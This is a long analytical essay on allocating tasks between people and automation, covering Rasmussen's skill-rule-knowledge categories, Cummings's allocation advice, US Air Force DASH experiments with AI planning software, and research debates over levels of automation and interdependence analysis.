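Jens Rasmussen introduced a method of classifying tasks by the thinking they require 29 years before the Defense Science Board published its framework. He developed it at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, drawing on studies of people who ran process plants and repaired computers. Many technical systems of the time could perform their planned functions without people but still needed staff to handle unforeseen situations. Rasmussen wanted to predict how people would behave in both daily routine and rare accidents, and he doubted that a single mathematical model could cover both.

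### Three kinds of behaviour

Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs almost no conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle or playing a familiar piece of music. People who do it well usually cannot explain how. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure to it, much as a cook follows a recipe. The procedure may come from experience, someone else's instructions or a problem the person solved earlier, and the person can normally describe it.

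When no procedure fits, people turn to knowledge-based behaviour. They have to state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans and test each one against the goal. They can test a plan by trial and error, or by predicting its likely result from a mental model, which is their understanding of how the parts of the system affect each other.

These categories describe how a person is working at a given moment, so the same task can belong to different categories for different people. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a guide to automated air defence for the US Army, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco point out that an experienced operator may do automatically what a beginner does by consciously following rules. People can also work in more than one category at once. For example, a cyclist who sees ice ahead and decides to take the corner slowly is still balancing by skill.

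### Signals, signs and symbols

Rasmussen linked each kind of behaviour to a different way of reading information. His example was a meter that measures the flow through a pipe with a valve.

- An operator who is holding the flow at a set value treats the needle's position as a **signal**. Its distance from the set value is an error, which the operator keeps correcting.
- An operator who checks the needle against a stored rule treats it as a **sign**. If the valve is closed but the meter still shows a flow, for instance, the rule is to recalibrate the meter.
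- If the meter goes on showing a flow after recalibration, the operator has run out of rules. The reading is now a **symbol**, something to reason with, and the operator may work out that there could be a leak.

The meter looks the same in all three cases, but the operator's intentions and expectations differ, so a designer cannot tell from a display alone how people will read it.

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania struggled to move from signs to symbols during the 1979 accident. One told Congress that he had taken a high reading to mean there was too much water in the system. He was interpreting the gauge through an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow, but no procedure covered what was happening. Rasmussen used their testimony to show how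 hard it is to stop looking for a rule that does not exist.

Rasmussen was mainly concerned with designing displays. He wanted designers to predict which kind of behaviour a display would prompt, and to choose one that suited the functions they had given the operator. Vicente and Rasmussen later turned this into two aims in *Ecological Interface Design*. A display should not make people think harder than the task requires, and it should support all three kinds of behaviour. Both aims apply once somebody has decided what the operator will do, and the categories were used to make that decision only later.

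### Cummings's allocation rule

Hawley and his co-authors took that step for air defence in 2005. They gave knowledge-based tasks to the operator and allowed either the operator or the computer to perform skill-based and rule-based tasks. The hard part of the design was then dividing up the rule-based tasks. They also advised designers to make any skill-based task left to people as simple as possible, for example by replacing a long series of keystrokes with a mouse click.

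They suggested that knowledge-based work belonged to people "by definition". But they also reproduced a diagram by Thomas Sheridan in which automation advances steadily towards more complex and less predictable tasks. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a boundary fixed by definition cannot move in the way Sheridan expected.

Cummings published a fuller version in 2014. She had spent more than a decade trying to get engineers to consider people early in a design, and found that this scheme worked better with students than lists of human strengths or levels of automation. She added uncertainty and expertise to Rasmussen's categories. Uncertainty arises when people or machines cannot determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. People acquire expertise by using their knowledge under very different conditions. The table gives her advice, with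 examples from aviation.

| Kind of task | Example | Advice on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate, if sensors reliably report the aircraft's state and errors |
| Rule-based | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning light | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Deciding to land an airliner on the Hudson River | Computers can help to organise, filter and combine data |
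| Expertise | Sizing up an unfamiliar emergency quickly, after experience of many others | People reason better, but a computer can assist as a teammate |

Flying is a good candidate for automation because an aircraft's instruments measure its motion far more precisely than a pilot can. A computer also avoids the lag of about half a second before a person's muscles respond. Reliable sensors matter just as much as the type of skill. According to Cummings, surgical robots in 2014 still needed a surgeon to guide them because their sensors were not reliable enough to close the control loop. A driverless car had great difficulty following a traffic officer's gestures, which human drivers follow with little effort.

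The engine warning is harder to automate, because somebody has to choose the right procedure before following it. Pilots cannot memorise every procedure, so they look up the one they need, and a single alarm may indicate any of several failures. A computer will carry out the steps more consistently than any pilot, but it will carry out the wrong steps if it has misidentified the fault.

The same weakness affects route planners. Clare, Cummings and colleagues observe in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such software typically considers only the variables its designers chose beforehand, with fixed weights. The fastest route on the map may be useless because of an accident that nobody entered. Cummings therefore saw rule-based work as particularly well suited to collaboration between people and computers.

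In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines, and the captain had to decide whether he could reach a nearby airport or should land on the Hudson River. He could not settle this by following a procedure, so he ran a quick mental simulation and chose the river. Cummings notes that the Airbus's flight control system meanwhile trimmed the aircraft, calculated the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. The work was therefore split between human and computer, with the captain making a decision that needed knowledge and the computer helping with the skill of holding the glide.

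Cummings's reading of Rasmussen is questionable on one point. She explains why skills suit automation by quoting his description of a person correcting an error signal, which is how control engineers design an autopilot. But Rasmussen wrote that people work this way only occasionally, in slow, precise movements such as drawing. In fast movements the senses are too slow for direct correction, so people rely on an internal model of the world. Her advice on flying still holds, because an autopilot does not have to fly the way a pilot does. But for the same reason, a category based on human thinking is only indirect evidence of how hard a task will be for a machine.

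Cummings continued to promote the scheme. In *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018), she presented it to people from various technical backgrounds as a way to think about allocation. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a record of a workshop session, quotes her complaint that literal-minded students who hear of a level five try to design to level five. At the workshop she also described how a few pieces of tape could make a computer vision system misread a stop sign as a speed limit. She still maintained that a person had to be involved wherever uncertainty was likely.

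### The coaching experiment

Cummings supported her case for collaboration with an experiment published in 2012. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had one operator supervise a team of unmanned vehicles that had to find an unknown number of moving targets, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

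The operator decided where to concentrate the search and which tasks to include in the plan. She also had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve the release of a weapon. The software assigned each task to a vehicle and set its time, planned the paths, and scheduled refuelling without her input.

The vehicles divided the tasks by a kind of auction. Each one calculated how much a task would add to the value of its own plan and bid that amount, and the highest bidder took the task. The software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second.

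But when the software searched for new targets, it planned only four waypoints ahead, because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the length of the path. If a vehicle could choose between eight directions at each waypoint, for example, there would be about 4,000 possible paths over four waypoints and nearly 17 million over eight. The operator could compensate by creating search tasks in distant areas where she thought targets might be. The software then sent vehicles there and planned the detailed search.

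At best, the system performed 50% better with this guidance than the automation did alone. Guidance made no significant difference to tasks that required precise and rapid calculation. This fits Cummings's rule, since people helped with judgements about where to look but added little to the arithmetic.

The result depends partly on the planner, however. Some of the operator's coaching made up for a planning horizon of four waypoints, and a planner that handled distant areas differently might have needed less of it. The software also tracked uncertainty about the targets but treated the condition of every vehicle as known and assumed that tasks would go as planned. Designers therefore cannot infer from the 50% figure how much coaching would help when a vehicle's own sensors are faulty.

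### Why the two schemes look alike

The Defense Science Board's definition of the echelon view does not use Rasmussen's categories, and Cummings did not base her scheme on echelons. She cited the Board only for its criticism that levels of automation concentrate on dividing roles between people and computers and neglect ways of collaborating. She was less critical of levels than the Board was, and credited them with giving engineers a language for discussing competing designs. She called her scheme "a different lens" and said she did not mean it to replace earlier work on roles and functions.

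The way engineers describe drone control probably adds to the confusion between the two schemes. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) presents it as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop handles navigation, including reaching waypoints on time and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the sensors. A separate loop monitors the aircraft's health.

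Cummings and Bruni's group associated the innermost loop with skill-based behaviour and the outermost with knowledge-based reasoning. They did not assign navigation, the loop between them, to a category, but in 2014 Cummings called path planning very rule-based. Together, these give a sequence of skill, rule and knowledge from the innermost loop to the outermost. Listing vehicle operator, team leader and mission commander beside that sequence makes the loops, categories and roles look like one scheme with three sets of names.

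The loops instead show which tasks depend on others. An aircraft must fly to navigate, and it must navigate to carry out its mission. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, numerous Predator drones crashed when operators violated this order of priority. One person at the lowest echelon can handle all three loops, so the loops do not correspond to ranks.

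The loops are useful for deciding what to automate first. The group compared earlier studies of one person controlling several vehicles and found that the researchers had automated the innermost loop in every one. Operators managed four or five vehicles when software also helped with navigation but needed their approval for its proposals. They managed eight to twelve only when software in the navigation or mission loop had at least the freedom to act unless the operator objected. These are rough figures from simulations, and the group estimated the levels of automation after the studies were done. The highest figure, twelve, came from a study of Tomahawk missiles, which fly one way and leave an operator little to do in flight.

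### All three kinds of task at every echelon

The search for the mobile missile launcher shows why a person's rank cannot determine what a computer should do. The table lists one task of each kind for each person, just after the link failure and the report of the new target.

| Echelon | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle operator | Keeps a camera on a moving truck by hand | Works through the checklist for a lost link | Estimates where the silent drone is from its last position, the wind and its fuel |
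| Team leader | Adjusts the search areas on a map while listening to the radio | Divides the ground between two drones using a standard search pattern | Works out why the launcher has not turned up where everyone expected it |
| Mission commander | Picks out important calls from several radio conversations | Checks the new target against the list of priorities | Judges whether the new target is a decoy meant to draw the drones away |

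Under Cummings's rule, software could check the new target against the mission commander's priorities if somebody has written them down clearly and tested the program. The vehicle operator's estimate of where the silent drone has gone is a worse candidate for automation, at least if nobody knows what failed besides the link. A designer who allocated work by rank might instead automate everything in the operator's row and leave the commander's row alone.

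The entries also move between columns. An operator who has lost the link to a drone fifty times may estimate its position by a rule of thumb. If the standard search pattern does not suit the terrain, the team leader has to work out a new one. A designer therefore has to ask who will do the task and under what conditions, which takes more work than sorting a list once.

Designers can combine the two schemes by using them for different questions. They can use the echelons to list the functions a mission requires, identify who is responsible for each, and find decisions that might conflict. They can then use skills, rules and knowledge to make a first guess at which functions a computer will handle well. In the search for the launcher, designers would find the conflict between the team leader's new plan and the commander's wish to send a drone elsewhere by using the echelons, but not by using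 Cummings's categories. This is because the conflict is between two people's decisions and does not depend on how either of them thinks.

Neither scheme establishes what a computer may do without permission. A commander could insist that a person check a target against the rules of engagement, even if that check were entirely rule-based. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco note that managers and performance requirements determine many allocations before any analysis begins. For example, they say nobody would accept a computer launching nuclear missiles without human consent, however well it performed. In their view, systematic allocation methods work best on the functions that remain.

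### Testing the 2014 claim

Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, was "for now" beyond what computers could do, because programs were brittle and nobody could reproduce human intuition in software. Machine-learning researchers were trying to change this, but she thought progress was slow, and cited an image-recognition program whose 15.8% accuracy was considered a breakthrough.

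Progress since then has been much faster than she expected. People now routinely ask language models to draft plans for situations that no written procedure covers. The US Air Force has compared planning software directly with military staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

#### DASH 2: thousands of plans

The second experiment took place in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After only two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

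Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a general's estimate that the software made plans about 400 times faster than human staff. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, as saying recommendations came 16 times faster. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than teams of people. Both speed figures may be right, because producing 30 times as many options in a sixteenth of the time would mean 480 times as many per minute, which is close to the general's estimate.

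The general, Robert Claude, also said that some of the plans would not work and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take one person five hours to check at a minute each. If 70% of the 300 were valid, 90 would be invalid.

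#### DASH 3: unfamiliar problems

The third experiment, in September 2025, came closer to testing Cummings's claim. The organisers gave staff from the United States, Canada and Britain problems that included planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce plans in less than a minute, and 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid.

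Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the experiment was unclassified, they also worked without their usual networks and data. These conditions probably lowered the human score, and a team of senior planners on familiar equipment might have done much better.

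The 97% figure applies only to the best program. Its developers had carefully converted the briefing material, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets, into a form it could use. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how many plans the Air Force scored, so readers cannot judge how much of the gap might be due to chance. Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that proposing a course of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

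Even with those reservations, Cummings's 2014 claim no longer holds as worded. The problems were unfamiliar to the staff, who had no stored procedure for many of them, so they were knowledge-based tasks in Rasmussen's sense. A computer produced workable answers faster and more often than people did. Cummings advised that computers could help to organise, filter and combine data, but designers can now ask more of them. Sheridan's picture of a moving frontier fits this result better than the idea that knowledge-based tasks belong to people by definition.

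The computer was less clearly doing knowledge-based work. Its developers had tidied the data, and the briefing included each weapon's probability of success against a given target. With that information, a program may be able to search through combinations and discard those that break a constraint, which is much closer to applying rules. The staff had to absorb the same pages in a hurry, and often forgot or misremembered them. A problem that requires knowledge-based reasoning from a person can therefore require mostly calculation from a computer. This limits the use of Rasmussen's categories for allocating tasks, since he designed them to describe people.

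The developers' preparation also fits Cummings's 2014 suggestion that engineers explore whether people could reduce uncertainty for the automation, as well as having the automation reduce it for people. In DASH 3, people did this before timing began, so the 19-minute and one-minute times don't include that work. A staff that receives a new set of documents every hour would have to repeat the work or find software that can do it.

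Later experiments have added little evidence about the quality of plans. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger one that combined tools from earlier rounds. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports Ohlund's view that decisions were again much faster, but Ohlund's team was still analysing the data in July. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, notes that air battle managers have no authority to order operations in space or cyberspace, so even an excellent plan for either domain would have to go to somebody else. Another round brought Air Force and Space Force staff together, and Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the data collected on their workload.

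### Does uncertainty still predict where machines fail?

Cummings's second addition, uncertainty, has held up better than her limit on what computers can do, but only for some kinds of uncertainty. If a planner knows that a missile hits its target seven times in ten, it can allow for the misses. Cummings recognised this in 2014, when she considered IBM's question-answering system Watson a case of low uncertainty because it could attach a confidence estimate to its answers.

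Machines have more trouble when important data are missing, or when the data are wrong and nothing reveals the error. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 applied its rules correctly but still classified the aircraft as a missile. This process required no knowledge-based reasoning from the computer, and the crew had difficulty because the display showed the wrong classification without indicating any uncertainty.

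The DASH experiments mostly tested unfamiliar problems with good data. In DASH 3, the simulation could not fully model the weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley reports that the organisers watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the software, and saw none. That is encouraging, but the programs worked from information people had prepared. The result is compatible with Cummings's view that machines fail under uncertainty, because the experiment removed much of the uncertainty.

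A direct test would use the same problems but introduce errors into the data. The organisers could give a jammer the wrong range in the spreadsheet, leave out a friendly unit, or send a false report halfway through. If the software's score fell much further than the staff's, designers would have good reason to keep using uncertainty to decide who should do a task. If both fell equally, they could use uncertainty only to judge how hard the task was.

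The second outcome is quite possible, because people also fail under uncertainty, as the crew of Air France flight 447 did. At the 2018 workshop, Cummings described a limited experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions but slowed people down in a simulated accident, although they did no worse than people using manual control. A designer who gives people every uncertain task assumes they will do better than the machine, and has to test that assumption for each task.

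Asking people to check the software's plans rests on the same assumption. In DASH 3, about half of people's own plans were unworkable. Recognising a bad plan may well be easier than making a good one, and Henley quotes a participant who found some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. But someone checking the best program's plans would have to find roughly three bad ones in every hundred, under time pressure, after seeing dozens of good ones. People do poorly at this kind of monitoring, as Fitts and his colleagues first warned in 1951.

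## What experiments and researchers said about levels after 2012

The Defense Science Board's task force based its case against levels on how planners had used them. It did not settle whether changing a system's level of automation changes how people perform, which experiments can test. Researchers have since disagreed about the answer, mainly because most of the evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks.

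### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two amounts of automation on the same task. To rank those amounts, they combined the ten-level scale and the four-stage model into one measure, the degree of automation. Software has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level or helps at a later stage. A program that proposes a search route therefore ranks above one that only predicts where the launcher will be.

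This ordering cannot rank two programs when one automates an earlier stage more and the other automates a later stage more. For example, one program might recognise launchers without any help but leave the team leader to plan the search, while another might leave recognition to the vehicle operator but offer the team leader a few plans. None of the 18 experiments compared such programs, but designers may well have to.

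The meta-analysts calculated a rank correlation for each measure in each experiment. It is +1 if the measure rose significantly with every step up in automation, −1 if it fell with every step, and 0 if there was no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Rose | No trend | Fell | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
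| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues use the term "lumberjack effect" for the pattern in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them doing worse when it breaks down. The name refers to taller trees falling harder.

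The improvement in routine performance is by far the best-supported result. Researchers conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, and the other three results are close to that limit. The figures were 3% for performance after a breakdown, just under 5% for situation awareness and nearly 6% for workload. They come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the figures and put all three above the limit. The method also doesn't account for the size of an effect, so a slight drop in performance counts the same as a disastrous one if both are statistically significant.

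The most useful claim for designers is that automating the choice of action, and not just the analysis of information, tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a breakdown. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysts think that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and are readier to take over. They advised designers who are worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They doubted the simpler advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

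The figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Judging by the published results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both.

In the search for the missile launcher, the software that marks shapes for the vehicle operator only analyses information, while the program that proposes a new division of the search area helps the team leader choose. If the claim is right, the team leader is more exposed to a failure than the operator, even though she approves every plan, so she should probably draw up a plan by hand now and then.

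### Professional operators in realistic simulators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Over about 20 years of realistic simulator studies, mostly of nuclear plant crews, they had found that human factors models were of little use for predicting results.

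| Task | Participants | Routine performance with more automation | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing drones (2009) | Military personnel who were not specialists in the task | Worse | No effect |
| Supervising several drones (2007) | Active-duty military personnel | No effect | No effect |
| Controlling air traffic (2005) | Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect |
| Flying an airliner (2001) | Airline pilots | Better | Not measured |

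More automation did not improve routine work in either of the two drone experiments. Only the air traffic experiment measured how people coped when they had to take over. The four experiments are therefore weak evidence about the more worrying half of the lumberjack effect, which is that people perform worse when a more automated system fails.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning also reported reanalysing four experiments from nuclear plant simulators. In one from 2009, software took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators might have lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases out of 144. After experts examined those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

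For another experiment, in 1998, experts sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They counted the devices' actions, then measured how long each device was active, with and without subtracting the work people did by hand. They found they could justify almost any classification. Anyone who scores a whole mission for autonomy faces this more basic problem too, as the ALFUS group did when it chose metrics and weights.

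Jamieson and Skraaning's main test of the lumberjack effect was *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a program that guided them through the steps. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

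Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that the failure was in a valve in the simulated plant, while the program kept working and could help the crew deal with it. This is like testing whether a team leader depends too much on planning software by cutting one drone's engine while the software keeps producing good plans.

The confusion may come from how Jamieson and Skraaning classified the experiment. Their 2018 table includes unpublished results from licensed nuclear operators that match the 2020 results on workload and situation awareness, so both sets very probably come from the same experiment. In the table they classified the performance result as routine performance, but in 2020 they treated it as performance after a failure and wrote that they had no measure of routine performance. Without one, as Wickens and colleagues pointed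 out, nobody can check whether a gain in normal conditions came with a loss in abnormal ones.

The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. After each scenario, operators judged which plant readings had been important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what a person needs to know to take over. Operators did report more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. But with only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in performance.

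Wickens and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether the effect occurs among professionals. The objections remove most of the evidence against the effect in expert work, but they add no evidence for it. A designer of military systems can reasonably treat the effect as a risk to test for in the actual crew, but should not use the 2014 figures to predict a loss of performance.

### What counts as a failure

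Part of the dispute is about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined the term too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation incidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out. They distinguished failures within the automation from systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor triggering a function that otherwise works. They put mismatches between the design and its users, such as a hidden mode of operation, in a separate category.

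The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved a missing identification signal and a director unaware of the batteries' mode. An air defence designer would learn little about either case from an experiment in which a program simply stops working.

Even this classification leaves gaps. In some drone experiments, the software gives bad advice because the commander's aims have changed, although every sensor and program works as intended. Something similar happens in the search for the launcher when the new target is reported. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a complementary classification based on Rasmussen's categories.

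Most laboratory studies also present several failures in one session. People often miss the first and then become better at spotting the rest, so an average over many failures probably overstates how well human supervisors would perform when a real failure occurs.

### The 2018 debate

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to levels. The issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, who had run some of the earlier experiments with Mica Endsley. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber listed these criticisms: designers should never use some of the levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question.

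Kaber still wanted to keep levels of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but considered levels handy and the best that researchers could offer designers. He proposed more finely divided models and thought it unwise to discard the old ones without a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning were ready to discard levels of automation. More detailed models need more detailed data about how people perform, and researchers had been asking for such data since the Fitts list of 1951 without getting it. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept itself was faulty, in which case refining it would not help. They also rejected the idea that critics must supply a replacement before discarding the levels, because a designer who trusts a bad prediction may be worse off than one who has none.

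Their best evidence came from airlines. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with rigid policies that arranged cockpit automation in levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations, which do not fit a single ranking. After some experience, the airlines dropped the levels and rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

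Jamieson and Skraaning also described a 2014 oil industry workshop where a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody spoke up. Silence is weak evidence, but the speaker's committee had discussed the idea over five or six meetings and judged it unsuitable for design.

The airline case is evidence against using one scale for a whole cockpit, much as the Board's task force objected to one level for a whole vehicle, but not against giving each function its own level. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defense of levels. They said that if designers need a scale for every function and let each setting change with circumstances, levels will end up describing individual cases and lose the general predictions that made them attractive. This is a fair objection to levels as a theory of human performance, but it matters much less to a commander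 who only wants to order that a weapon must wait for approval.

Researchers planning highly automated nuclear plants named other questions that research into levels did not help them answer. They asked whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one program that communicates on behalf of them all. They also asked whether one operator should handle the exchanges with that program or everyone should hear them. Military designers face the same questions as soon as a program's proposal affects two echelons.

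Other researchers defended levels. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying some parts of the model behind the lumberjack effect and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley defended the level of automation as a choice that designers have to make. Her point still applies even if levels predict performance badly, because designers must decide whether software that proposes a search plan waits for approval.

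Christopher Miller warned about what is lost when people divide a continuum into steps. In his earlier work on delegation, he had similarly pointed out how much the size of a task can vary within a single level.

The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming still treated the level of automation as one of several design decisions. Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it, so it is not an independent assessment of the debate.

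### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich offered designers a different method, which they had been working towards before the Board reported. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained that existing approaches to human-machine cooperation all relied on levels of autonomy to judge machines and allocate tasks. They included function allocation and supervisory control in this criticism, which goes too far, because Fitts and colleagues allocated functions long before anyone numbered the levels.

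Their method and the Board's framework have overlapping origins. Bradshaw and Johnson wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* with Robert Hoffman and David Woods in response to the Board's 2012 report. Woods had served on the Board's task force.

Interdependence means the ways in which people and machines rely on each other while doing joint work. To analyse it, designers fill in a table in three steps:

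1. They list the tasks and break each one into parts.
2. For each part, they rate how well each party could do it alone, and what each could contribute in support of the other.
3. They choose workable combinations and derive what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The table below applies these steps to one task from the search for the missile launcher: deciding which parts of the lost drone's area still need searching. The ratings are invented.

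| Part of the task | Planning software | Team leader | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which images arrived before the link failed | Can do it alone from its records | Could do it by hand, but too slowly | A map that shows the ground covered by those images |
| Judge whether the images would have revealed a launcher | Can detect blurred images, but may overlook trees that hide the ground | Can do it reliably, but has no time to check every image | A way for the software to point out doubtful images, and for the leader to mark ground as unsearched |
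| Redraw the search areas | Can do it alone in seconds | Can do it slowly, and can spot a plan that ignores the commander's priorities | A preview of the new plan, and time to change it before the drones turn |

In the row about judging the images, the team leader is the more reliable judge, so the designers let her decide and have the software support her. She needs to observe which images are doubtful and why the software picked them. She also needs to predict what the software will do with ground she has not marked, since it might take the missing mark as approval and count the ground as searched. To direct the software, she needs a quick way to mark a strip of ground and have the next plan include it. The software must register her mark before it calculates the new areas, and it must also register whether she is still looking at the images or has finished.

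None of these requirements follows from setting the choice of search areas at level 5. The echelon grid helped designers notice that somebody had to decide about that ground, and this table lists what they need to build so that she can make that decision.

The ratings also show which parts have a backup. If the software stops flagging doubtful images, the leader can still sample some herself. But nobody can replace lost records of received images in time, so the designers might store a second copy.

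The method takes a lot of work. One task has produced three rows, and a full mission would produce hundreds. A third person or another type of drone adds a column to every row. Designers also have to rate reliability before anyone has used the system, so they lack much of the data that is also missing from models of levels. They still have to state who has the final say. The row on redrawing the search areas calls for a preview and some time, but it doesn't specify whether the software should wait for the leader or go ahead when the time runs out.

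Evidence that the method helps is mostly indirect. Reviews of experiments on transparency, which means showing people what software is doing and why, have found that it can improve situation awareness and recovery from failures. Slides published by NASA also present transparency as a way to reduce the harm from failures of highly automated systems. This evidence supports the demand that people be able to observe and predict what a machine does, but it does not show that designers who fill in the table produce better systems than designers who choose a level and then think carefully about the display. The 2014 meta-analysts found no benefit from clearer displays in their 18 experiments, although they thought they had too few to rule one out.

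### Newer studies of levels

Researchers have continued to compare levels of automation. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025), Schreck, Matthews and colleagues tested two arrangements close to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Students with no nuclear experience worked through an emergency procedure in a plant simulator. In one condition, the software acted once the student approved, and in the other it acted largely by itself but the student could intervene.

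Overall workload was 22 out of 100 when the software waited for approval and 25 when it did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But students felt significantly more time pressure when the software did not wait, rating it 28 on average against 19. They also responded about a fifth faster on a side task in that condition. The students may have had more attention to spare and still felt rushed, because they had to keep up with a program that did not wait for them. Schreck and colleagues compared between 30 and 44 students, depending on the measure. They studied workload and trust, so the results do not show who would have recovered better from a breakdown.

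The result fits poorly with the general prediction that more automation means less work for people. It does suggest that people notice the step from approval to veto, which is some support for treating that step as a real boundary. Students in an earlier experiment without automation reported a workload of 31, but this comparison is less informative because they worked in crews of three, while these students worked alone.

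Findings from driving are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, after some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload and others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

The step from analysis to choice has come up again in a warning about software that advises on decisions. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that such software often automates a person's decision when its designers only meant to support it. The person may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. This is an argument about design, not an experimental result, but it describes a common way to move from analysis to choice without noticing,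 which is to start with a program that sorts the evidence and then add a recommended answer.

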